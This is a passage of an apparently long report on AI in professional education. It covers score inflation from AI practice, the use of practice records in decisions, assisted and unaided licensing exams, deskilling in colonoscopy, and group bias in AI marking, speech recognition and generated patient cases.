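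Score inflation is a rise in scores without a matching rise in competence across the field the test samples. Koretz describes two kinds of preparation that can cause it without cheating. Reallocation means moving study time from untested topics to tested ones. Coaching means practising details of the test itself, such as how to eliminate wrong options. Reallocation leaves the score accurate for the tested topics, but coaching can inflate scores even on those. Neither always inflates scores. A student may move time to an important topic that needs it, and a little coaching on an unfamiliar format can make a score more accurate.

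Suppose pharmacy consists of 20 equally important topics, and the licensing examination always draws its questions from the same eight. A candidate who knows 60% of every topic gives a chatbot the past papers and asks for more questions like them. After answering several hundred, he knows 85% of the material in the eight topics and has not studied the other twelve.

| | Before AI practice | After | Change |
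|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examined topics | 60% | 85% | +25 |
| Twelve other topics | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Examination score | 60% | 85% | +25 |
| Knowledge of the whole field | 60% | 70% | +10 |

The last figure is (8 × 85 + 12 × 60) / 20 = 70. His score rose by 25 points and his knowledge by 10, so 15 points of the rise are inflation. A classmate who revised evenly and knows 75% of every topic scores 10 points less than he does, although she knows more pharmacy.

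Coaching could widen the gap between a candidate's score and his knowledge. If the candidate has also learned to spot wrong options by their wording, and would get only 75% on the eight topics without any options, his knowledge of the whole field is 66% and his score is inflated by 19 points.

Real examinations are less predictable than this one. Whether a chatbot inflates scores also depends on what the student asks for. If the candidate had asked for questions on all 20 topics, his score and his knowledge could have risen together. But a student with an examination in a month has a reason to ask only for the eight. GPT-4o also kept producing questions on familiar topics even when Anschuetz and colleagues wanted neglected ones for the Swiss examination.

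Making every question relevant to practice does not prevent score inflation, as Koretz argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005). All eight topics tested in the example matter to pharmacists, but scores are still inflated because the examination leaves out twelve others.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes this account and attributes score inflation to lax test security, whatever the stakes. If that is right, licensing boards that keep their questions secure have less to worry about. The two explanations predict different results when a board writes new questions on the same eight topics. A candidate who has memorised leaked questions will do worse, but the pharmacy candidate will not, because he has learned those topics. Only questions on the other twelve topics would expose the gap in his knowledge. Both kinds of inflation can occur in the same examination.

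### How to detect inflation

To detect score inflation, researchers need a second test of the same field that candidates have had no reason to prepare for. American schools had such a test, the low-stakes National Assessment of Educational Progress. The education blogger Eduwonkette (2008) pointed out that scores on the states' own tests had risen significantly more than scores on the national test since the No Child Left Behind Act, which held schools accountable for results.

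Researchers could randomly assign candidates to practise with or without AI, then give both groups the licensing examination and a second test that covers all 20 topics without offering answer options. If the AI group led by ten points on both, the gain would be real, but if it led by ten on the examination and two on the second test, most of the gain would be score inflation. Supervisors' ratings from the first year of work would be a further check, since Koretz's "acid test" of preparation includes performance in the real world.

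No study of AI practice appears to have made this comparison for a licensing examination. The two closest studies, both described earlier, suggest different answers. In Stockholm, the gain was mainly on generic history questions, which could mean either that practice inflated scores or that it taught a sound routine for history-taking. In Shantou, practice scores predicted OSCE marks about as well when no practice case had covered the complaint as when one had, but the study did not measure how much participants gained from practice.

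### When practice results become evidence for a decision

One response to the weakness of a single examination is to collect many smaller samples. The medical education researchers Cees van der Vleuten and Lambert Schuwirth developed an approach called programmatic assessment, in which each small assessment mainly provides feedback and none alone decides whether a student passes. A committee later considers all the results together to decide whether the student may progress, and it needs more results for more serious decisions.

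Averaging a student's interview scores reduces errors that vary independently from case to case, but not errors that every score shares. If one score is typically off by 12 points because of independent errors, the average of 16 will typically be off by 12/√16 = 3 points. But if the AI marker gives everyone five points too many, the average will still be five points too high after a thousand interviews.

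AI practice tools record dates, transcripts and scores for every student at almost no extra cost. A committee might want this kind of record, and a school can start using it for decisions without planning to.

| Who uses the practice record | Purpose | What a poor record can cost the student |
|---|---|---|
| The student | Choosing what to practise next | An evening on the wrong topic |
| A tutor | Finding students who need help | An unnecessary meeting |
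| A committee, for borderline students only | Settling a doubtful case | A repeated year |
| A committee, for everyone | Part of the normal evidence | A place on the course |

The software and questions stay the same throughout, and each step has a reasonable motive. The tutor wants to help, and a committee with a doubtful case wants all the information it can get. But a student who practised in October to find her weaknesses may learn in June that the committee has read about them.

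Students who expect a committee to see their practice records have a reason to practise differently. Suppose one student works on the complaints she finds hardest and averages 62%, while another repeats chest pain until he averages 88%. The first has made better use of the tool, but the second looks safer to a committee. Other students might look up answers, have a second chatbot suggest questions, or avoid asking anything that shows confusion. The record then becomes less useful to both the tutor and the committee. Koretz notes in Education Week (2008) that testing only a sample of a subject is not a big problem while the stakes are low. A committee that raises the stakes of practice may damage the evidence it wants to use, as Campbell's law predicts.

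There is still a good case for using practice records. A final examination tests each candidate on one day, perhaps after a bad night's sleep, whereas a practice record covers months. If a student has missed dangerous drug allergies in 30 of 40 interviews, ignoring the record could put patients at risk. But to be fair, schools must warn students in advance that their records will be used, and the warning gives students a reason to change their behaviour. Keeping quiet would preserve honest practice for one year at most, until the first students found out. Trials of AI practice have not measured how much students change their habits when they know others will see the results.

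### The case for examining candidates without AI

The pharmacy example assumes that candidates should know all 20 topics themselves. But they will probably spend their careers working with AI that can answer questions on every one of them. Examiners therefore also have to decide whether the construct to be measured is what a professional can do alone or what they can do with AI.

The argument for testing unaided ability goes like this:

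1. Professionals will sometimes have to act when AI is wrong or unavailable.
2. To do so safely, they need knowledge and skill of their own.
3. If candidates use AI in an examination, the AI may supply the answers, so a good score does not show that they have this knowledge.
4. A licence should therefore depend on an examination without AI.

The first two premises have support. Radiography students, for example, became less accurate when they saw an image-reading AI's wrong decisions. Alex Scharaschkin, who leads assessment research at the English examination board AQA, argues for the second premise in *What's a good exam in the AI era?* (Pozniak, 2026). The argument is that students who know less can reliably hand over less to AI, because they are less able to judge whether its response is reasonable.

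One objection to unaided examinations is that they test whether candidates can produce an answer, not whether they can notice that someone else's is wrong. A pharmacist may be unable to recall a dose but see at once that ten times the usual amount must be a mistake. Another may know the dose and still approve the wrong one because the screen looks authoritative. Their unaided scores could be a poor guide to which of them is safer.

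Another objection is that the examination doesn't test how well candidates use AI. Rose Luckin, an emeritus professor at University College London who has spent decades evaluating educational technology, tells Pozniak that supervised handwritten papers end up "certifying nothing about whether they can use those tools well". Her objection suggests that passing an unaided test should not be enough for a licence, though it does not refute the argument for unaided testing.

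### The case for examining work done with AI

The rival argument starts from the job:

1. A licence should show that someone can do the job safely.
2. Professionals will do much of the job with AI.
3. On some tasks AI does better than professionals do alone, so a competent professional will use it and needs to use it well.
4. A licence should therefore depend on work done with AI.

Evidence for the third premise became much stronger on 22 October 2026, when Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the results. In simulated cases, MAI-DxO requested information, ordered tests and revised its diagnosis as results came in. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case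 Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians worked alone, whereas physicians in a hospital can consult specialists about a baffling case. The simulation also did not measure treatment or what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

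These results also complicate the argument for unaided testing, because a physician who solves 36% of such cases may not recognise the 17% that the AI gets wrong. But checking a suggested diagnosis is often easier than finding one, and many AI mistakes can be caught without exceptional skill. For example, anyone who has asked the patient about allergies can spot one that the AI invented.

The study does not show that a licence should depend on assisted work. It compared the AI with physicians working without it, so it could not measure what a physician adds to the AI's work. If an AI system can pass by itself, so can a candidate who copies its answers. For example, if the AI that candidates may use is right in 80 of an examination's 100 cases, a candidate who copies it will also be right in 80.

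| What the candidate does | Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every AI answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Corrects half of its errors and leaves the rest alone | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Corrects half of its errors but overrules ten right answers | 70 | 10 | 80 |

The first and third candidates get the same total, although one has contributed nothing and the other knows some medicine but trusts the AI too little. The separate columns show the difference. The total will become even less informative as AI improves, because a candidate who accepts every answer from a system that is right in 98 cases will score 98.

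In the 20 cases the AI gets wrong, patients have only the professional to protect them, and a candidate who copies the AI helps none of them. A supporter of assisted examinations could reply that this candidate is still safe enough, because copying usually produces good diagnoses. That may be true for the average patient, but if society accepts the risk to the others, it is hard to see why the candidate needs a demanding licence.

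Assisted scores also depend on the system that candidates use. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a preprint on an earlier version of MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o3 model was right in 78.6% of cases at an estimated cost of $7,850. MAI-DxO, which organises the work of such models, reached 79.9% at an estimated $2,397. Two equally able candidates could order very different amounts of testing because one had a better tool. An examination board could give everyone the same system, but candidates who passed would hold their licences for decades after that system went out of use.

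### Testing both separately

The two arguments conflict only if a single score has to serve every purpose. Scharaschkin tells Pozniak that examinations should probably also test whether learners can use AI intelligently and appropriately, though he expects formal examinations in England to keep a large traditional component. Luckin wants the handwritten paper to be one of several kinds of assessment, and favours those in which students explain their reasoning aloud, defend a position under questioning and submit work in stages.

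A medical board could set one paper without AI and another in which every candidate uses the same system. In the second, examiners would include cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, and score the two kinds separately, as in the table. Candidates would have to pass both papers. If the board averaged the results instead, a candidate who scored 45% without AI and 85% with it would get 65%, and the AI would have made up for missing knowledge.

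Setting two papers is worthwhile only if they measure different abilities. The Minnesota law trial weakly suggests that they do, since students with strong memos often made them worse when revising with Gemini, although chance could explain part of that pattern. Splitting a fixed examination time between two papers would also make each score less reliable. Candidates who know that examiners have included AI errors will look for them harder than a tired doctor would at the end of a shift, so the assisted paper might overstate how well they supervise AI at work.

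### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning it wrongly

The dispute would matter less if professionals kept their own skills however much they used AI. Three terms describe how using AI might harm those skills. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) describes deskilling as the gradual erosion of independent clinical reasoning and other parts of competence. Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning a skill wrongly, for example by picking up the AI's mistakes.

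Relying on software to read electrocardiograms can harm doctors' skills in three ways. A cardiologist who has let software read them for ten years may lose the ability to read a difficult one. A junior doctor who has always had the software may never gain that ability. Another junior may learn from a faulty program to see a heart attack in a harmless pattern, and will confidently repeat the error when the software is off.

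The proposed mechanism for trainees resembles the argument about effort in practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a review of accounts of the problem, explains that delegating work to machines deprives trainees of repetition, correction and consolidation. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* suggests that over-reliance may be especially harmful early in a career, though it argues that AI will augment doctors overall. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* feared that doctors would "stop practising interpretation" of heart tracings. Others thought that software that highlights the relevant part of a tracing could help to teach interpretation. These expectations come from people who know the work, but still need testing.

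A final examination without AI can detect never-skilling and mis-skilling before a candidate gets a licence, but not deskilling, which happens afterwards. The risk of deskilling is therefore a better reason to retest practising professionals than to keep AI out of the final examination.

### What happened when Polish doctors worked without AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The system is an image-recognition tool, not a language model, and the centres used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before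 the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Before they had the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Once they had it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

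The AI may not have caused the fall. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra workload could be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. Those patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The researchers also did not know how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which is when they look for growths, so they could not check whether doctors were working faster.

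Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each of the 19 had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so it would be surprising if they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have grown used to AI assistance and paid less attention, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest reduced focus and motivation as an explanation. If so, a re-examination might miss the problem, because doctors concentrate when they know someone is testing them.

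The study also gives a reason to be careful when comparing people with and without AI. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if their control groups had become worse at working alone.

Later work has not confirmed the fall in unaided detection. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, examined the question in doctors with different levels of experience, measuring how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. It cites one observational study that suggests a fall in unaided detection and a prospective trial that found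 neither gain nor loss of skill.

Very little of this evidence concerns trainees, and the Polish study included none. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials in the relevant group, but those trials measured how many growths the doctors found with the AI on, so they provide little evidence of how well the doctors had learned to find growths without it.

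A study like the Polish one could not detect never-skilling, because beginners have no earlier skill to compare with. Researchers would have to follow trainees who learn with AI and trainees who learn without it, then test both groups without AI. To look for mis-skilling, they could check whether the AI-trained group's mistakes matched the AI's more often than the other group's did. The randomised trials described earlier also tested students without AI, but only after minutes, weeks or a few months of AI use, whereas learning to perform colonoscopies takes years.

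## Whether AI marking and feedback treat student groups alike

Scores and comments that are sound for most students may still be unfair to some groups. An AI marker treats groups unequally if it gives different marks to equally good work. A gap in average marks is not enough to show this. Suppose that medical students whose first language is English average 74% on an AI-marked practice test, while other students average 66%. The marker may still be fair, because one group may know more medicine. The marker can also be unfair when the averages are the same, for example if it marks down a group that knows more.

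### Comparing students of equal ability

An item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from different groups succeed on it at different rates. Examiners usually estimate ability from scores on the rest of the test. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts students into ability bands and compares the groups within each band.

In an invented example, 300 medical students in England answer two practice questions on diabetes. English is the first language of half of them. Question 1 asks which drug doctors usually prescribe first. In question 2, the patient says he has been "spending a penny" (an old British expression for urinating) five times a night.

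| Ability band | First language | Students | Question 1 correct | Question 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | English | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Higher | Other | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Lower | English | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Lower | Other | 100 | 40 | 40 |

On question 1, 67% of the English group and 53% of the others are right. But within each band the groups do equally well (80% in the higher band and 40% in the lower), so the whole gap comes from the difference in ability. On question 2, the English group leads by 20 points in both bands. The method combines the bands into one ratio:

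ratio = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the English group, C and D are the corresponding numbers for the other group, and N is the number of students in the band. For question 1, the ratio is (5.33 + 8) / (5.33 + 8) = 1, which means no difference between the groups. For question 2, it is (10.67 + 12) / (4 + 5.33) = 2.43, so at equal ability, the odds of a right answer are about 2.4 times as high for students whose first language is English.

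This result does not settle whether question 2 is unfair. The expression may belong there if the question is meant to test whether students can understand patients in England, but it is a source of construct-irrelevant variance if the question is meant to test knowledge of diabetes. Dale, Abulela and colleagues (2025), in *Are medical school preclinical tests biased for sex and race?*, likewise treat the statistic as a reason for experts to review an item, not as proof of bias. They analysed three tests at an American medical school and flagged 10 of 49 anatomy items, 6 of 40 histology items and 5 of 45 physiology items. Because they checked each item for both sex and race at a lenient threshold, chance alone would flag about one item in ten, which is close to the physiology result. Most of the flagged items were badly written or had unclear images.

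A single ratio can miss an item that favours one group among weaker students and the other group among stronger ones. The method also cannot detect a fault that affects the whole test. If an AI marker takes a mark off every answer written in second-language English, the students who wrote those answers fall into a lower ability band, and each item then looks fair. Detecting this requires giving the marker the same work under different conditions.

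### The same essay from a different student

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers kept each essay the same but added one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American." They looked for words that became more or less common in the comments.

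| Description of the student | More common in comments | Less common in comments |
|---|---|---|
| English language learner (compared with no description) | "vocabulary", "verb", "mistake" | "evidence", "argument", "reasoning" |
| Learning disability (compared with no description) | "great", "easier", "simpler" | "reasoning", "analysis", "compelling" |
| Black (compared with White) | "great", "powerful", "systemic" | "evidence", "claim", "unclear" |
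| Hispanic (compared with White) | "English", "cultural", "family" | "evidence", "reasoning", "counterargument" |
| Female (compared with male) | "love", "empathy", "wonderful" | "claim", "data", "explain" |

The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, so a model that comments on grammar after reading "English language learner" is partly following instructions. But the essay contained the same grammatical mistakes however the student was described, and a student's race is no guide to what feedback the essay needs. The difference puts students at a disadvantage, because an essay with a weak argument got less comment on its argument when the writer was described as Hispanic (last column of the table).

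Describing the student as an English language learner raised the share of words typical of that label from 4.9% to 8.7%, while describing the student as female raised the corresponding share only from 6.1% to 6.7%. Some increase was inevitable because Tan and colleagues had picked the words from the same comments they measured. They did not test whether students would learn less from the altered comments.

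When the prompt gave only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily, the shifts were much smaller and less consistent than when it described the student, and they were often hard to tell from noise. A student who pastes an essay into a chatbot without personal details therefore runs less risk than one whose college platform passes on a record of race or disability.

There is less evidence on marks. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same school essay different scores depending on the supposed writer's race, family income and type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports that changing "White" to "Black" lowered ChatGPT's score for one essay by a young child. This illustrates the problem, but one essay is too few to show how often it happens.

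The clearest result on gender and marks comes from *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 5,592 American school essays and found that gender made almost no difference. It cites an earlier study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language. Gender may affect comments more. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) swapped words such as "he" and "she" within essays. Comments on the female versions were often more directive ("Avoid overly complex sentences"), while those on the male versions left more choice ("You could develop..."). The effects were small to medium.

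### Second-language writing

An AI marker can treat second-language writers differently even when they are not labelled as such, because their writing contains signs of it. In the style experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, Llama marked essays down by 1.35 points out of 10 for non-native phrasing, and Qwen by 0.90. Qwen also took off 0.40 points for such phrasing in mathematics. However, the experiment used imitated second-language English rather than real students' work.

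*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, by writers with 11 first languages. Gayed had first trained the model further on 480 other TOEFL essays. Among essays that human raters had placed in the same band (low, medium or high), the model scored writers with European first languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) higher than those with East Asian ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. The model moved 51% of the European group's low-band essays up to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

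The model may be biased against features of East Asian writers' English, or the European essays may really have been better within each band, since the bands are wide (the medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5). Gayed could not separate these explanations, but the published figures give some support for real differences in quality. The 11 languages rank in nearly the same order by how generously the model scored them within bands as by the share of their essays in the high band, which ran from 61% for German to 17% for Japanese. An unbiased marker would produce this pattern, because stronger groups tend to sit nearer the top of each band, but so could a marker that had learned to associate certain sentence patterns with weak essays. Imbalance in the training essays is unlikely to be the cause, because Korean and Spanish writers supplied almost equal numbers, yet the model marked one group harshly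 and the other leniently.

Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to guess whether each writer was a native speaker. It was right about 82% of the time on average across six essay topics, but labelling every writer a native speaker would have been right 90% of the time. When GPT-4o correctly identified the language background, its scores were further from the human ones for non-native writers than for native writers, by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale. Non-native writers had no such disadvantage when it failed to identify the background. This does not show that GPT-4o recognised non-native writers and then marked them differently, because the scoring took place in a separate session and the features that revealed a writer's background may themselves have made the essay harder to score.

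Second-language students may also be suspected of using AI when they didn't. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity* (2026), a review on medical students, reports that AI-text detectors wrongly flagged more than half of essays by non-native speakers, whose simpler vocabulary and sentences resemble a model's predictable output.

### When language is part of the construct

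The TOEFL is meant to measure English, but a pharmacology test is not. A student who writes "Patient must not stop suddenly the prednisolone" has given correct advice about a steroid in imperfect English and should get full marks. If the same student tells a patient to take a tablet "with meals" when it should be "between meals", the mistake could do harm, and a test of counselling should count it.

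*AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication* (Qiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review on international dental students, separates learning dentistry in a second language from talking to patients in it. Marks for knowledge should therefore ignore English that is imperfect but clear, while marks for communication should depend on whether the patient understood. Students need not lose marks for an unfamiliar accent in either case. In law, marking written work also requires separating language errors that change the meaning, such as writing "may" for "shall" in a contract, from those that don't, such as a missing "the" in revision notes.

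A teacher can ask an AI tool to mark content and clarity separately, but this may not be enough. The two models that Jadhav and colleagues tested penalised style even after being told not to.

### How speech recognition errors reach a score

Many tools for practising consultations turn the student's speech into text. An error in the text can make the virtual patient answer a question the student didn't ask, and the student can then lose a mark. In *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025), models scored OSCE interviews from automatic transcripts, and 26 of the 28 criteria could be scored from the text alone. An accent or speech impairment that causes transcription errors can therefore affect a student's marks on criteria that have nothing to do with speech.

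Suppose two nursing students each ask all 40 questions on a checklist, but the transcription software garbles the key word in 2% of one student's questions and 10% of the other's. If the marker gives no credit for garbled questions, the students will average 98% and 90% for the same interview. A good language model may use the context to interpret "war for in" as "warfarin", which would narrow the gap.

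The accuracy of speech recognition depends heavily on the speaker. Researchers measure it with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) reports that OpenAI's widely used Whisper system handles accents well overall, though its accuracy varies with the speaker's first language. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) found an error rate of 3.64% on standard recordings and a higher rate on calls from two regions of Scotland. The calls were conversations and the standard recordings were read aloud, so accent may explain only part of the difference.

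Speech recognition makes far more errors when a speaker has a speech impairment. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, for example after a stroke or with cerebral palsy. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), Whisper's error rate rose from about 11% for the mildest impairment to 68% for the most severe. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that error rates in earlier studies often exceeded 30% for moderate impairment. At such error rates, a practice score is a poor measure of how well a student interviews.

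Hesitations are another source of errors. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that second-language speakers use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of words spoken with hesitations or repetitions. In *Virtual vs. standardized patients* (2026), medical students interviewed a speech-driven virtual patient in child psychiatry, and 57.3% of its 1,037 replies were wrong. Most of the errors came from misrecognised input, most often because the software treated an "ehm" or an "ok" as a new question. The software matched questions to prepared answers, which a language model would not need to do, and the study did not compare native and non-native speakers. But a student who says "ehm" twice as often would presumably get more irrelevant replies from such a system.

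However, group averages are a poor guide to any one student. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the speaker who hesitated most had only an average number of transcription errors.

Clinical conversation is also hard to transcribe. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of clinical documentation, reports that commercial systems almost never transcribed the heart drug metoprolol succinate correctly. Google's and Amazon's systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" wrong more than 90% of the time. Listeners use these sounds to show attention, so a transcript that omits them could lower a student's mark for empathy. The review also found more errors on filler words for Black speakers.

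### The patients AI invents

Fairness also concerns the people in the practice cases. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 American patient cases covering 18 conditions, then compared the patients with published figures on who has each condition. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was too high by 44 percentage points with o3-mini and 31 with DeepSeek-R1. The models also exaggerated the share of whichever gender was more common among real patients.

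Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 overrepresented Black patients in conditions such as sarcoidosis, lupus and high blood pressure. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 in an earlier study of GPT-4, so the newer models were no better in this respect. A sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" to justify the choice of patient, but no figures.

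Suppose 40% of real patients with a condition are Black, but a chatbot writing practice cases overshoots that share by 44 percentage points. In 25 cases of the condition, a student will meet about 21 Black patients instead of ten. Knowing that a condition is more common in one group helps with diagnosis, but this student may learn to use race as a shortcut and then miss the condition in a White patient. That would be a form of answer-matching, and it would raise the student's practice score.

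Docking and colleagues did not test whether stereotyped cases affect decisions, but an experiment with 376 medical students and first-year doctors suggests that patient descriptions can. According to The Pathologist's *Bias Study Raises Concerns Over Medical Education* (2026), participants answered the same questions with or without details such as race, gender identity or sexual orientation, and the details influenced their diagnoses. The experiment looked at patient details in test questions, so what students would learn from hundreds of stereotyped practice cases is still unknown.

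Asking for more variety can replace one distortion with another. Andrew and Montalbano (2025), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for examination-style cases of five inherited conditions. At first, every patient belonged to the group that textbooks associate with the condition. The researchers then asked how common each condition was in other groups and requested new cases. For sickle cell disease, the share of African American patients fell from 100% to 25%. The disease affects about 1 in 350 African American newborns and 1 in 2,070 American newborns overall. If about one in seven American newborns is African American, more than 80% of newborns with the disease are African American, so the original 100% was closer to reality than the revised 25%. A teacher who wants realistic variety needs to give the model actual figures.

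Models also differ in which groups they leave out of teaching cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) found that the Chinese model Baichuan left out minority ethnic groups more often than Qwen and Ernie did.

Reading cases one at a time is unlikely to reveal any of this. No student or expert reported biased content in the GPT-4o imaging questions that Linde and colleagues tested. Still, each case of lupus in a Black woman is plausible, and only a count shows that hardly any of the lupus cases involve other patients. Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, reviewed 72 studies and found that most evaluations relied on small expert panels. A law teacher could do a similar count for clients, recording who appears as landlord, tenant or accused.

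### Human examiners differ between groups too

Human markers, the usual alternative to AI, can also treat student groups differently. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, overpraise students from minority groups and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. Teachers also tend to expect less of students with learning disabilities and English language learners. The comments in the essay experiment follow the same pattern. Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit".

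Evidence on clinical examiners is less clear. Dale and colleagues describe a British study in which medical students and doctors from minority ethnic groups tended to score lower than White ones. Its researchers concluded that examiner bias and candidates' communication skills were unlikely to be the main causes. Bias may still contribute, but replacing human examiners with AI would not necessarily close the gap.

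AI can mark more accurately than people overall and still be unfair to some groups of students. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* describes a study of notes by 168 first-year medical students, in which GPT-3.5 made errors in 1% of scoring decisions and the actors who had played the patients made errors in 7.2%. If all of GPT-3.5's errors fell on a tenth of the students, those students would face an error rate of 10%, which is higher than the actors' average.

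Bias in a model also affects more students than bias in an examiner, because a school may use the same model for everyone, while an examiner marks only the students at one station. But bias is easier to test for in a model, because researchers can give it the same script a thousand times under different names. An examiner would recognise the script the second time.

### What a fair comparison needs

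The registered experiment *Teacher Biases and AI* is well designed to compare human marking with AI-assisted marking. It randomly assigns teachers to mark the same handwritten script under different student names, working without AI, with an ordinary chatbot or with a trained AI assistant. Adding the AI's own marks for the same scripts and names would show whether the AI treats students more equally than teachers do.

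When researchers test whether a student's name affects the mark, the AI should mark each script in a fresh session. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that work submitted earlier in a conversation biased the marks for later work. In a shared session, a script might get a lower mark because it followed an excellent one, and the researchers could mistake this for an effect of the name.

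Professional schools have particular reason to run their own checks, because most of the evidence on marks and comments comes from school essays and English tests. Medical and law students have usually passed demanding entry requirements, so their English may vary less. Many of their answers also contain facts that a marker can check, and style mattered little in the mathematics and programming answers that Jadhav and colleagues tested. But legal essays and reflective accounts of placements are more like the essays that lost marks. The evidence on invented patients is more directly relevant to medical teaching, though it doesn't cover the newest models.

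Comparing groups' average marks will rarely be enough to detect unfair marking within one school. Suppose 15 students in a class of 100 are second-language speakers and marks typically vary by 10 points between students. The difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/15 + 1/85), or about 2.8 points, so the school could easily miss an unfair penalty of three points. The school can instead have the AI mark the same 100 scripts before and after someone corrects the English. If the change in mark typically varies by three points between scripts, the standard error of the average change is 3/√100 = 0.3 points. The school can check spoken consultations the same way, by scoring each interview from the automatic transcript and again from one that a person has corrected against the recording.

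## Which students gain and which fall behind

Students may not benefit equally from practising with AI, even if its questions, comments and marks are sound. They have equal access if they can all open the same tool, equal use if they all practise with it about the same amount, and equal benefit if they all learn about the same amount from it.

In an invented example, a pharmacy school gives 100 students the same chatbot. Sixty are well prepared for the course and 40 are less prepared. Three-quarters of each group use the chatbot, so the groups have equal access and equal rates of use.

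| | Well prepared (60) | Less prepared (40) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who use the chatbot | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Average exam score without the chatbot | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Average exam score with the chatbot | 76 | 47 | 64.4 |
| Change | +6 | −3 | +2.4 |

The less prepared students have lost three points, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 29. If the pass mark is 50, more of the less prepared students will probably fail. A school that looked only at the average would miss this and would probably keep the chatbot.

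Students can also fall behind others while still learning. If the less prepared group had gained one point and the others six, everyone would know more pharmacy, but the gap would still have grown. A wider gap matters little for a licence with a fixed pass mark, but it matters more when students compete for a limited number of training places.

### Who has to check the answer

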